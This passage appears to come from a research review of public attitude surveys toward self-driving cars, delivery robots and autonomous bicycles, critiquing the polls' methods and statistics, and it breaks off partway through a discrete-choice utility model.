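The broadest comparison outside the United States comes from the International Social Survey Programme, which put the same questions to people in 29 countries in 2024. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that 57 percent were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Concern was above average in the United States and highest in the Philippines, while people in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most. In an analysis that also covered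 robotic surgery and job losses, differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes, and the rest was among people within the same country.

In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, the British were the most uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, presented this as a worldwide ranking, although YouGov had compared only eight countries.

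### The European survey of 2019

In September 2019, well before most Europeans could have met an automated vehicle, interviewers for a special Eurobarometer survey by the European Commission spoke to 27,565 people in the 27 EU countries and the UK. *An acceptance divergence* (Marques dos Santos, Duboz and colleagues, 2022) reports that most respondents did not feel comfortable with automated vehicles on the roads, and only a minority would consider buying one. Because the survey covered both using these vehicles and sharing the road with them, it is a useful earlier benchmark for the 2026 polls.

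The researchers then looked for types of respondents with a method called latent class analysis. It assumes that the population consists of several hidden groups, and that each group has its own probability of giving each answer. Software searches for the group sizes and probabilities that make the observed combinations of answers most likely. A person then belongs, with some probability, to each group. The researchers used five questions:

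- whether the person would be ready to use a fully automated vehicle,
- whether the person would be comfortable travelling in one without a human supervisor,
- whether the person favored "the deployment of fully automated vehicles on our roads",
- whether the person had heard about such vehicles in the past year,
- whether the person would consider buying one.

To keep the number of groups manageable, the researchers merged the four answer options into two, plus "don't know". They tried models with one to eight groups. The six-group model scored best on the statistical criterion they trusted most, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra groups. But with six or seven groups, some had fewer than 1,000 people, so the researchers chose five.

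None of the five questions is about walking or cycling near an automated vehicle, and only the one about deployment comes close. The groups therefore mostly reflect people's attitudes as passengers and buyers. Someone who would happily ride in an automated car but dreads cycling near one could be classed as an enthusiast.

Marques dos Santos and colleagues also used software to classify the tone of 19,540 news articles about autonomous cars, published in the EU and the UK between March and November 2019. Negative articles were prevalent, while EU policy documents were mostly positive. The Commission's 2020 strategy aimed for large-scale automated mobility by 2030. Public opinion was closer to the tone of the newspapers than to that of the policymakers, but we can't tell from this whether the newspapers shaped people's views or reflected them.

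### Cities where the cars already drive

People in cities with robotaxis, such as Los Angeles, can judge self-driving vehicles from experience, at least as bystanders. Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February 20 and May 10, 2026, for LABarometer, a regular survey. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9 percent rated autonomous vehicles such as Waymo's as safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any way of travelling in the survey. Only 5 percent had used an autonomous ride-hailing service in the previous year, compared with 28 percent for services such as Uber and Lyft.

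The researchers considered it unclear whether people distrusted the technology or feared how other drivers would react to it. When asked about safety from harassment or crime, 23 percent of respondents rated driverless vehicles as safe, compared with 17 percent for ride-hailing with a driver. A poll that asks only about "safety" may mix traffic safety with safety from harassment or crime, and the latter hardly applies to a bicycle that people ride alone.

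In Texas, Waymo serves Dallas, Houston, Austin and San Antonio, and FOX 4's *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) mentions dozens of complaints in Austin about vehicles stalling, speeding and crashing. *Poll* reported in June that Texans surveyed by a group called SAVE-US supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. This doesn't contradict the national polls, since support for the technology and willingness to ride are separate measures.

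Even in Waymo's service areas, only about 30 percent of parents would let their children ride in a robotaxi, according to a poll reported by InsideEVs. In cities where Waymo doesn't operate, 12 percent would. Familiarity may explain this gap, but Waymo chose its cities, and their residents may have been more receptive from the start.

The best-known surveys of pedestrians and cyclists on this question come from Pittsburgh. BikePGH, the city's cycling and walking advocacy group, ran them in 2017 and 2019, while companies were testing self-driving cars on local streets. It asked people how safe they felt sharing the road with these cars and with human drivers, and left room for comments. In 2017, respondents who had met a test car on the street expected more safety benefits from such cars than those who had not. BikePGH reached many respondents through its own membership and channels, so the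 sample was self-selected and had a strong interest in cycling and walking. The respondents do not represent the whole city, but they are similar to the people who would meet autonomous bicycles most often.

Several academic teams have since reanalyzed BikePGH's responses with different statistical methods, and readers could easily mistake their papers for separate surveys. When the papers agree, they show that the result doesn't depend on the method, but they all use the same respondents.

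### Has the unease fallen?

The longest American survey series comes from AAA, the country's largest motoring club, which asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Fortune (2017) and Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) covered the early surveys, and Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* covered those from 2022 to 2024. The latest figure appears to be in FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). It comes from AAA's interviews with more than 1,000 drivers in January 2025.

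| AAA survey | Afraid to ride (%) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 78 |
| 2017 (published in March) | 78 |
| Survey before that of May 2018 | 63 |
| May 2018 | 73 |
| 2022 | 55 |
| 2023 | 68 |
| 2024 | 66 |
| January 2025 | 61 |

Fear is lower than in 2016, but it did not decline steadily. It rose by 10 points in one interval and 13 in another, far more than chance would produce with samples of about a thousand. The drop from 66 to 61 percent is close to what chance could produce. AAA reports that 13 percent of drivers would trust the technology, up from 9 percent a year earlier. The remaining quarter or so neither fear nor trust it, and could come to do either.

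In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues analyzed a yearly probability survey of licensed drivers aged 16 and older who had at least some familiarity with vehicle automation. Between 2019 and 2025, comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars declined, while comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, from November 2026, found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars, though they tended to think such cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most would be comfortable on self-driving trains and the Underground, especially with a member of staff on board. Comfort with trains is little help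 in predicting how people would receive an autonomous bicycle, because trains run on their own tracks, away from pedestrians, while the bicycle would share its path with everyone.

YouGov's repeated American questions allow a closer look at the past year, including the people outside the car.

| Answer (% of US adult citizens) | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe as a passenger | 64 | 61 |
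| Unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with the cars | 66 | 62 |
| Unsafe as a driver in a city with the cars | 64 | 58 |
| Human-driven car safer at a crosswalk | 68 | 61 |
| Oppose driverless taxis in own city or town | 58 | 51 |

The earlier column comes from YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), with 1,164 respondents. Each poll has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so only changes of more than about 5.4 points between them are unlikely to be due to chance. The answers about feeling unsafe as a passenger or pedestrian changed by less than that, but the crosswalk question and opposition to local taxis each changed by 7 points, and all five figures moved in the same direction. In an earlier wave of *Driverless Cars*, the figures for feeling unsafe were 63 percent as a passenger and 64 percent as a pedestrian, close to those in September. Unease may have started to decline in 2026. In October,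 *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) also described Americans as possibly warming up to the cars.

Opposition to self-driving taxis has fallen faster than people's sense of being unsafe near them. People may be getting used to the prospect of these cars without feeling much safer crossing the road in front of one.

### Why two polls of one country can differ widely

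British polls from 2026 produced widely differing figures. On January 29, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults whether fully driverless cars "should or should not be allowed on British roads", and how willing they would be to ride in one if they were allowed. In June, the Greater London Authority, the capital's regional government, asked 1,053 Londoners whether "in principle" they supported or opposed the use of autonomous passenger vehicles in London (*Autonomous Vehicles Polling*, 2026). YouGov asked another 1,000 British adults about driverless taxis in a separate survey.

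| Respondents | Subject of the question | Negative (%) | Positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults, January | Allowing the cars on British roads | 62 | 20 |
| The same adults | Being a passenger | 68 | 23 |
| Londoners, June | Using the vehicles in London, in principle | 42 | 29 |
| British adults, separate survey | Trust in driverless taxis | 79 | 17 |
| The same adults | Not comfortable riding "under any circumstances" | 59 | – |

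The gap between 62 and 42 percent is the most instructive because YouGov surveyed people online for both polls, so a change of pollster can't explain it. The GLA's question let people answer "neither support nor oppose" and described the vehicles as taxis run for a ridesharing company. The January question required a yes or no answer about cars with no human driver on board. Londoners also aren't typical of Britain, and companies were preparing to launch robotaxis there during the year. Any of these differences could account for some of the 20 points. To find out how much the wording matters, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of one sample.

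A poll's answer options affect the share of negative answers more than the share of positive ones. In the United States, the positive shares agree fairly well: Pew found 23 percent at least somewhat comfortable riding, Batur and Pendyala found 25 percent comfortable, and YouGov found 29 percent who would feel safe. But Pew counted 71 percent as uncomfortable, while YouGov counted 61 percent as feeling unsafe and had more people who weren't sure. People who like the idea tend to say so in any format, while doubtful people's answers depend more on the options offered. The favorable share is therefore probably the better figure for a journalist who wants a stable number.

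Poll questions also differ in how much commitment they involve, and taking a ride in a driverless car is a much smaller step than owning or leasing one. In a Gallup poll from October 2025, reported by the Miami Herald, about 19 percent of Americans said they would own or lease a driverless car. In YouGov's poll of May 2026, 32 percent said they definitely or probably would want a ride in one.

Surveys differ in whom they count as the public. AAA interviews only drivers, and the AAA Foundation's analysis also leaves out drivers with no familiarity with automation. Neither includes people who don't drive, who do much of their travelling on foot, by bus or by bicycle and would encounter these vehicles mainly from outside. The BMG Research survey reported in Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis* covered 1,540 people over 16 in Great Britain, whether or not they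 drove. A clear majority wanted the government and regulators to act before the taxi services expand.

Samples differ even when pollsters define the public in the same way. Whether someone has ridden in a driverless car is a factual question, yet the share who had was 5 percent in Pew's February poll, 7 percent in Batur and Pendyala's survey of about the same time, and 4 percent in YouGov's May poll. The true share is unlikely to have fallen, since the services were growing. These differences matter because early riders are much more comfortable with the cars than everyone else, so a panel that includes more of them will seem less uneasy.

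Results for small groups within a poll are even less reliable. The share of YouGov's respondents in the US Northeast who were very worried about driverless cars rose from 30 percent in September 2025 to 44 percent in May 2026, while the national share fell from 35 to 33 percent. Each poll included fewer than 200 northeasterners, so the regional figures could be off by about nine points either way. Some of the rise may be real, but it would be premature to conclude that worry in the Northeast grew that much.

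Sponsors can influence a poll too, mostly by choosing the questions. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) reports a poll of UK adults conducted in April for the launch of the Institute for Driverless Transport. Asked about possible benefits, a slim majority named at least one, but the most common single answer was that driverless cars offer none. The sponsor's name suggests an interest in driverless transport, so the questions were probably not chosen to produce that answer.

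## Are small self-driving vehicles accepted more readily than self-driving cars?

People probably accept small self-driving vehicles a little more readily than self-driving cars, but the difference looks modest and may not be due to size. The main evidence comes from a 2020 survey in Magdeburg, the German city where university engineers have been developing an autonomous cargo bike. Other surveys cover delivery vehicles and sidewalk robots. These resemble an autonomous bicycle to a person walking past, but they never carry a rider.

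### The Magdeburg survey

Kastner and colleagues sent letters to 6,000 Magdeburg residents through the city's registration office and advertised in a daily newspaper. Between April and June 2020, 1,116 people answered online or by telephone, so fewer than one in five letter recipients took part. The researchers removed incomplete and unreliable responses, leaving 1,099. The respondents' average age was 41, about seven years below the city's average, and the researchers judged them better educated than the population as a whole.

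The first half of the questionnaire was about autonomous driving in general, and the second half was about autonomous cargo bikes. In each half, respondents rated five statements on a five-point scale. One favorable statement was that the introduction of autonomous driving in Germany is a positive development for the future. An unfavorable one, about autonomous transport bikes on the road in Magdeburg, began "I would be worried", so the researchers reversed its score. Respondents also rated the introduction of each technology overall, from "absolutely unacceptable" through "undecided" to "completely acceptable".

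The average acceptability was 3.85 for the cargo bikes and 3.58 for autonomous driving. The gap of 0.27 would result if about one respondent in four rated the bikes one step higher and everyone else rated both the same. It is a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect, but in a sample this size it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Both averages are above the midpoint of 3, so these respondents leaned towards accepting both technologies. They were more favourable than respondents in most polls on self-driving cars, probably because the question was about introducing the technology, not riding in it or walking past it.

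### Problems with the comparison

The survey asked about "autonomous driving" rather than self-driving cars, and that phrase could also cover trucks and buses. Kastner and colleagues reasonably assume that most people connect it with cars, but some respondents may have been comparing an entire future traffic system with one tricycle. The location also changed, from Germany in the first half of the survey to Magdeburg in the second.

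The cargo-bike questions also came after an information slide. It described a three-wheeled bike, under development in the project, that would ride "autonomously and considerately" on cycle paths and obey the traffic rules. It also explained how the bikes could spare people the long walk from the streetcar stop to the workplace. The researchers wanted everyone to start with the same information, which makes sense for a vehicle that hardly anyone had heard of. But they describe no similar introduction to autonomous driving, and respondents had already been told that the bike would ride "considerately", which is what a worried pedestrian would want to know.

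Small influences can shift answers by this much. When Tennant and colleagues asked European drivers twice within ten minutes, the drivers' comfort rose by the same 0.27 points, though on a longer scale, even though they hadn't seen a car. The Magdeburg respondents had seen a slide briefly advertising the bike. We can't tell how much of the gap the slide explains, because the survey had no group that didn't see it.

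It is also unclear what the two averages measure. For autonomous driving, the paper reports averages of 3.24 for men and 3.07 for women. Men and women make up nearly the whole sample, so the overall average on that measure must fall between those figures and can't be 3.58. Kastner and colleagues must have used two measures without saying which was which. The 3.58 and 3.85 probably come from the single overall rating, whose answers vary more, and the lower figures from the five statements. On what seems to be the statement measure, cyclists gave the cargo bikes 3.33 and car drivers 3.20. That would put the bikes only about 0.1 ahead of autonomous driving, although the paper leaves out the averages for pedestrians and public transport users, which could change this.

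The comparison between cyclists and car drivers has an error of its own. The paper gives a t value of 0.63 and calls the difference significant at p < .05. The t value is the difference between two averages divided by the amount that difference would typically vary by chance:

t = (3.33 − 3.20) / √(0.58²/n₁ + 0.53²/n₂)

Here 0.58 and 0.53 are the groups' standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. The groups had 709 members in total. If they were about equal in size, t is about 3.1, and moderately unequal sizes barely change it. The same formula reproduces the paper's t of 5.1 for men and women. A t of 0.63 would give a p of about 0.5, far from significant, so the 0.63 is almost certainly a misprint and the conclusion still holds. Cyclists did find the bikes more acceptable than car drivers did, by 0.13 points, but the researchers themselves warn against making much of the difference.

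### Perceived benefit

Kastner and colleagues then used regression to see which answers were associated with high acceptability. For the cargo bikes, perceived benefit was by far the strongest predictor, with a standardized beta (an effect measured in standard deviations) of 0.50. The whole model explained 43.7 percent of the variation in acceptability.

| Predictor | Cargo bikes (beta) | Autonomous driving (beta) |
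|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefit of cargo bikes | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Perceived benefit of autonomous driving | – | 0.40 |
| Attitude towards autonomous driving | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Attitude towards cargo bikes | 0.10 | – |
| Intention to use green transport | 0.13 | – |
| Belief that cars should have priority | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Concern for nature as a guiding value | – | −0.11 |
| Liking for cycling | – | −0.06 |
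| Discomfort with digitalization | – | −0.05 |

A dash means that the paper lists no significant effect. The row for attitudes towards autonomous driving is the most relevant to the comparison with cars. These attitudes had an effect of only 0.11 after the model accounted for how useful people thought the bikes were. People may have judged the cargo bike mostly on its own merits, and not as a small self-driving car. But those who dislike automation probably also see fewer benefits in an automated bike. The model includes that part of their dislike in the effect of perceived benefits, so 0.11 likely understates the connection.

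The 0.50 also calls for some caution because the benefit and acceptability scales overlap. One benefit item called the bikes a "win–win for the population" on the way to climate-friendly transport, and one acceptability statement was about a positive development for the future. It would be odd to agree with one and reject the other, so part of the 0.50 comes from asking similar questions twice. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who like an idea tend to credit it with benefits.

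The table also contradicts the paper's summary, which links environmentally friendly values to higher acceptability of both technologies and discomfort with digitalization to lower acceptability of both. In the regressions, people with stronger concern for nature found autonomous driving less acceptable, but their concern made no significant difference for the bikes. Discomfort with digitalization mattered only slightly, and only for autonomous driving. People who intended to travel by green transport found the bikes more acceptable. If environmentally minded people prefer the cargo bike to the self-driving car, it may be because it is a bike, not because it is small.

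### Meeting the bike in virtual reality

In September 2020, 115 of the survey respondents came to the Elbedome laboratory for a follow-up study. A 360-degree screen and a floor projection surrounded them with life-size street scenes from a German city. As they walked through the scenes, they met the cargo bike in typical traffic situations and rated whether they felt safe around it, whether its signals helped and whether it behaved as they expected. Earlier tests in the same project had suggested that people prefer simple visual cues and sounds like an ordinary bicycle bell.

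Afterwards, participants answered some of the original survey questions again.

| Measure | Survey | After virtual reality | People compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the cargo bikes | 3.53 | 4.19 | 75 |
| Likelihood of using them | 3.35 | 3.78 | 97 |
| Perceived benefit | 3.83 | 4.13 | 82 |
| Feeling able to choose green transport | 4.13 | 4.48 | 86 |

Acceptability rose by 0.66 points after people encountered the bike virtually, more than twice the gap between cargo bikes and autonomous driving in the survey. Taken at face value, the virtual encounter affected acceptability more than which technology people were asked about.

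However, everyone in the follow-up had volunteered for a second study by the same project, and no control group answered the questions twice without seeing the bike, so nobody can say how much the answers would have risen anyway. The last row of the table gives reason to suspect that they would have risen somewhat. Its sample item says that the respondent can choose a climate-friendly means of transport if they want to, and the average rose by 0.35 even though no such bike was available in September 2020. Kastner and colleagues think that people who had seen the bike could better judge which means of transport were open to them. They may be right, but perhaps participants were in a better mood about transport after an entertaining afternoon. The months in between could also have played a part, since many had answered the first survey during Germany's spring lockdown.

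The acceptability comparison covers 75 of the 115 people. Respondents could choose "no indication" for any question, which may explain the missing 40, and those who declined to answer could well have been less convinced. The starting average of 3.53 is also hard to interpret because it is unclear which measure it uses. It is below the full sample's 3.85 on one measure and above the 3.2 to 3.3 on the other, so the volunteers began either less or more accepting than their neighbors. Attitudes towards the cargo bikes, also measured both times, did not change significantly.

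The follow-up is therefore decent evidence that a well-behaved virtual bike doesn't put people off. A bike that hesitated or blocked the path might have produced a different result, but the study didn't include one.

### What people require of a delivery vehicle

Schomakers and colleagues studied what a small self-driving vehicle would have to do before people accepted it. They compiled a list of requirements from interviews with ten people, two focus groups with fifteen people in total, and a workshop with nine experts in logistics, traffic and vehicle technology. In 2021 a market research company surveyed 1,000 people in German cities and suburbs about these requirements, with quotas for age and gender.

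The vehicle was the DuckTrain, the courier-following vehicle mentioned earlier. It is about the size of a standard European pallet, travels at up to 25 km/h and can join a convoy of up to five. Respondents saw pictures of it in traffic and rated each requirement from 1 ("not important at all") to 6 ("very important").

| Requirement | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe braking | 5.66 | 0.69 |
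| Stopping if something gets between the vehicles | 5.64 | 0.73 |
| Lights and good visibility | 5.60 | 0.72 |
| Safety in difficult weather | 5.59 | 0.72 |
| Clearing space in critical situations | 5.43 | 0.98 |
| Clear signals of driving direction | 5.41 | 0.83 |
| Parcel tracking | 5.34 | 0.86 |
| Privacy of the delivery customer | 5.28 | 0.92 |
| Keeping enough distance from people and objects | 5.20 | 0.98 |
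| Limited speed | 4.97 | 1.10 |
| Limited number of vehicles in a convoy | 4.86 | 1.07 |
| Limited payload | 4.68 | 1.23 |
| Assessing hazardous situations by itself | 4.23 | 1.35 |
| Splitting the convoy to let overtaking cyclists in | 4.22 | 1.52 |
| Limited height | 4.01 | 1.37 |

Basic safety, such as reliable braking and stopping, ranked highest, and respondents largely agreed about it. They were less sure about machines that make decisions. They disagreed most about convoys that split themselves, and nearly as much about vehicles that judge hazards for themselves. Schomakers and colleagues suggest introducing such unfamiliar behavior gradually and with clear signals. This is workable for a vehicle that follows a courier, because the courier can judge the hazards, but an autonomous bicycle crossing town alone has to assess them itself.

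The height limit ranked last among the requirements. The low ranking of size and speed limits surprised the researchers, because such limits had been a main topic in the preliminary discussions and earlier studies had found that people worried about delivery robots as obstacles. But respondents were looking at pictures of a vehicle the size of a pallet, so they had little reason to demand a height limit. They might have answered differently if the pictures had shown a van, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that people don't care much about size.

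Every requirement on the list scored at least 4, so the ranking depends on fairly small differences near the top of the scale. Respondents could also rate every requirement as important without giving anything up. The researchers acknowledge both problems and suggest that later studies make people choose between requirements.

The answers about lanes and speeds come closer to showing what people would tolerate.

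| Where the vehicle travels | Acceptance (1–6) | Highest accepted speed (km/h) | Vehicles in convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 3.70 | 19.4 | 2.6 |
| Bike lane | 3.64 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| Sidewalk or pedestrian area | 3.17 and 2.37 | about 6 | 1.8 |

The midpoint of the acceptance scale is 3.5, so respondents only just accepted the vehicles on roads and in bike lanes and leaned against them on sidewalks and in pedestrian areas. The paper describes opinion on pedestrian areas as ambivalent (average 2.37) and says that respondents rather rejected sidewalks (3.17). These two averages were probably swapped, since the lower one should go with the stronger rejection, but both are below the midpoint either way.

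The speed respondents accepted in a bike lane is less than half of what the DuckTrain can do, and slower than most people cycle. Cyclists would have to overtake it constantly, yet respondents gave one of their lowest ratings to the function that would make overtaking a convoy easier. Schomakers and colleagues note that respondents want slow vehicles but don't want obstacles, and attribute this contradiction to a lack of trust in autonomous driving. An autonomous bicycle on a cycle path would face the same problem, although it would be easier to pass than a convoy.

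Most respondents also accepted data collection for automated driving, but they were less happy with cameras than with other ways of sensing the surroundings. The Swiss prototype bicycle uses a stereo camera alongside its laser scanner, so some bystanders may object to being filmed even if they trust the bicycle to brake.

### A scooter that only warns its rider

The evidence on scooters is weaker still. For a master's thesis at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, *Trust and Perceived Safety of Vulnerable Adult Road Users*, Azarbayjani (2024) surveyed 195 adults about "AI-enabled" e-scooters. A person rides these scooters the whole time, while the software watches the surroundings, warns of obstacles or fast-approaching vehicles, and may help with speed or lane keeping.

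Respondents chose between this scooter and an ordinary one at the same price. The 92 who preferred the ordinary scooter or weren't sure then picked their main concern from four options. Sixty-seven percent of the answers were about whether the AI would react properly in all traffic situations. Privacy accounted for 12 percent, hacking for 11 percent and added complexity for 10 percent.

About half of the sample hesitated over software that only assists, and most of them doubted its judgment in traffic, much as the German respondents doubted a delivery vehicle's ability to assess hazards. The scooter's small size apparently didn't remove that doubt. The thesis can't show whether a larger vehicle would have caused more doubt, because it didn't include one.

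The sample is also narrow. Azarbayjani recruited through university classes, email, social media and flyers around Charlotte, offering a $3 gift card, and 83 percent of participants were between 18 and 35. The screening questions excluded people with many conditions, including low vision, serious hearing difficulty and impaired mobility. A quiet vehicle on a sidewalk could be most dangerous to these people, so a study of "vulnerable" road users that leaves them out probably understates concern.

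### Robots on the sidewalk

Delivery robots are the small self-driving vehicles that the public has encountered, though only one in eleven Americans had seen one, according to Alice 96.5's *National Delivery Driver Week* (2025), a radio station's summary of a poll. In the same poll, 40 percent thought the robots were a good thing, 35 percent opposed them and 25 percent had no opinion. In YouGov's poll of May 2026, 51 percent opposed driverless taxis in their own city or town. The lower opposition to delivery robots may reflect an advantage for small vehicles, but the polls asked different questions, only the taxi question was about the respondent's own town, and the station doesn't name the pollster.

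An older source, *Public Perception of Delivery Robots in the United States* (2018), is more favorable. This white paper from the US Postal Service's inspector general reports that many more Americans liked delivery-robot concepts than disliked them. Respondents were judging concepts, though, and the most popular one was a robot that would accompany and help a mail carrier.

Customers have mixed opinions about delivery robots. In YouGov's *Signed, sealed, delivered*, from early 2025, 37 percent of British online shoppers felt somewhat or very negative about robots delivering packages. In the American edition, one in five felt very negative.

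Survey results differ much more when each survey reaches only one side. Starship, which runs delivery robots at US colleges, surveyed 5,000 students on 65 campuses in 2025. According to Robotics 24/7's *Starship Technologies survey reports robots have 97% approval rating*, 97 percent of the students loved or liked the robots. In Chicago, the office of 1st Ward alderman Daniel La Spata circulated an online survey after a community meeting with two robot companies. Futurism's *You've Been Served* reports that, of roughly 500 responses, nearly 83 percent "strongly disagreed" that the robots should operate deeper into the ward.

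Neither figure represents the general public. The company surveyed campus users, many of whom had ordered food from a robot, and it had an interest in publishing good news. The alderman's survey reached residents who cared enough to answer, just after a meeting full of complaints. The students also benefited from the robots by getting food delivered, while most people on a Chicago sidewalk got no benefit and had to walk around them. In February 2026, La Spata announced in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* that the robots would not expand beyond the existing pilot.

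A month later, robots crashed into two Chicago bus shelters within seven days. Government Technology quotes La Spata asking, "What does the city gain? What do our residents gain?" These questions are about benefit, which also mattered most in the Magdeburg regression. Kyle Lucas of Better Streets Chicago, a pedestrian group, objected that no vehicles had roamed the sidewalks before.

### How much of it is size?

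Small self-driving vehicles can do much less harm in a collision than cars, mainly because they carry less kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries* (2026), Vignesh Ram of Serve Robotics says that a delivery robot carries 1/3,000th of a car's kinetic energy. The figure is plausible for something that moves at walking pace. An empty 30 kg bicycle at 5 km/h, for example, carries 1/5,000th of the energy of a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h, because the car has 50 times the mass and 100 times the squared speed. The advantage is smaller for a 100 kg cargo trike at 15 km/h, which carries about 1/170th of the car's energy. Compared with the bicycle, the trike's extra speed adds more energy than its extra weight.

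Ram gave that figure in response to a petition with thousands of signatures, whose supporters complained of blocked sidewalks and collisions with people, pets and cyclists. A low-energy vehicle can still trip someone or force a wheelchair user into the road. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, a 2026 study of a delivery robot in crowded streets, cites earlier research that found problems with distraction, obstruction and accessibility, none of which depends much on kinetic energy.

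Surveys about vehicles that people ride themselves offer a rough test of whether people accept smaller vehicles more readily. *San Francisco pedestrians speak up* (Greenberg, 2026) reports a survey by the advocacy group Walk San Francisco with almost 300 responses. Shared e-scooters gave 55.3 percent of respondents significant safety concerns at least weekly, while 60 percent rarely or never had a problem with e-bikes, which are usually larger and heavier. Respondents chose to take part and were probably more worried than the average pedestrian, but that shouldn't affect the ranking much. Acceptance seems to depend on where people ride and leave the vehicles, and 18 percent of respondents had tripped over one. Autonomous bicycles that parked themselves properly could do better than scooters here, but an autonomous scooter that stopped in the middle of a sidewalk would do no better than a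 badly parked ordinary one.

On roads, being small probably helps, because people compare a small vehicle with the car or van it might replace. *Shared Autonomous Cargo Bike Fleets* makes a similar argument about space, proposing the bikes as an alternative to fleets of self-driving cars that would crowd out other uses of the street. On a sidewalk, people compare a small vehicle with no vehicle at all, so it is little comfort that it is 1/3,000th as dangerous as a car. Cycle paths are somewhere between the two. The German respondents accepted delivery vehicles there almost as readily as on roads, provided that they went at about 12 km/h. At that speed, an autonomous bicycle would frighten few people but would delay many cyclists.

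## Does unease stop people from choosing an autonomous bicycle?

Unease probably makes some people less likely to choose an autonomous bicycle, but for most potential riders it seems to matter less than price and waiting time. The main evidence is the US study by Coretti Sanchez and Larson, who asked the same people how they felt about autonomous bicycles and whether they would have taken one on a trip they had recently made. By their estimates, the difference in attitude between two respondents who differ in sex, race and education can be equivalent to about $3.20 a ride. That figure reflects more than unease, because the attitude score also includes doubts about whether the bicycle would be useful.

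### Six choices based on a real trip

Coretti Sanchez and Larson recruited 1,925 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 730 of them. They aimed for similar numbers of people who usually walk, cycle, drive, take public transit or take taxis, because a random sample of Americans would have been mostly drivers.

The researchers excluded people who lived in towns or rural areas of fewer than 150,000 people, lived more than 20 minutes from a transit stop, hadn't recently used their usual way of getting to work, or didn't know how to ride a bicycle. That left 947 people. The researchers then removed trips that were implausibly short or long, such as those over two hours. These limits make sense in a study of demand, because someone who can't ride won't order a bicycle. But the 118 people who couldn't ride would still meet autonomous bicycles on the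 street, and the study provides no data on their unease.

Each respondent described a recent trip for which they could have considered cycling, alone or combined with transit. The survey software looked up travel times for that trip on Google Maps. Respondents then read a short illustrated introduction to autonomous bicycles and chose six times between keeping their original way of travelling, taking an autonomous bicycle all the way, and combining one with public transit.

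Only the price and the wait changed from one choice to the next. The price was $0.10, $0.20, $0.40, $0.70 or $1.50 a minute, and the wait was 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15 minutes. Each respondent saw six of the 30 combinations, chosen at random. A 15-minute ride could cost from $1.50, about the price of an ordinary shared bicycle, to $22.50, in line with the most expensive e-scooter services. Respondents had to imagine the traffic, the bike lanes and how many empty bicycles would be on the street, because the tasks included no information about them.

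Asking people about a trip they might cycle overstates how popular bicycles are. To correct for this, the researchers sent a follow-up survey asking respondents whether they would cycle each of eight invented trips. The researchers used the answers to identify trips that people might plausibly cycle in the National Household Travel Survey, a federal survey of how Americans travel, and weighted their respondents to match those trips. They assumed that nobody would switch to an autonomous bicycle for the remaining trips.

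### Eleven statements and one attitude

After the six choices, respondents rated eleven statements on a five-point scale.

| Subject | Statement, in short |
|---|---|
| Cycling | It is enjoyable and good exercise |
| Cycling | I would do it only in good weather |
| Cycling | It feels safe in my city, which has enough bike lanes |
| Public transit | It is efficient and reliable |
| Public transit | I know how to get where I'm going on it |
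| Environment | Using more sustainable transport is important |
| Environment | What I do each day can help to limit global warming |
| Technology | Innovations make our lives better |
| Technology | I enjoy being among the first to use new things |
| Autonomous bicycles | They would be "both convenient and fun" |
| Autonomous bicycles | I would feel "uneasy about encountering" them in the streets |

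Factor analysis produced three factors, which Coretti Sanchez and Larson describe as an orientation towards sustainable and active travel, enthusiasm for technology, and perception of autonomous bicycles. They used only the last in their final model because it gave the most accurate predictions and was closest to their subject. It is based on the two statements about autonomous bicycles. Someone who disagrees that the bicycles would be convenient and fun, and agrees with the statement about feeling uneasy, scores high on what the researchers call negative perception.

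The first statement is about riding and the second is about being a bystander. Someone who thinks the bicycles are harmless but pointless would get a fairly high score, and so would someone who would love to ride one but dreads meeting one. The model doesn't include the statement about safe cycling, so it can't separate any people who turned down the autonomous bicycle because they consider all cycling dangerous from people who object to the automation.

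### How a logit model turns utility into choices

Economists describe a choice by assigning each option a utility, a number for how attractive it is to a particular person. The researcher can measure some of what makes an option attractive, such as its price, and calls this part V. Everything else goes into a random term. If the random terms follow a certain bell-shaped distribution, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option i has a simple form known as the logit model:

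P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + exp(V₃) + …]

Only differences in utility affect the choice probabilities. If a person has two options with the same V, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If the V of one falls by 0.38, its chance falls to 41 percent. Odds, the probability of choosing an option divided by the probability of not choosing it, are often easier to work with. A fall of 0.38 in an option's V multiplies its odds by exp(−0.38), or about 0.68, whatever they were before.

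Coretti Sanchez and Larson estimated the utility of riding an autonomous bicycle all the way as

V = constant + attitude effect − 1.17 × cost − 4.64 × riding time − 3.75 × waiting time − other terms

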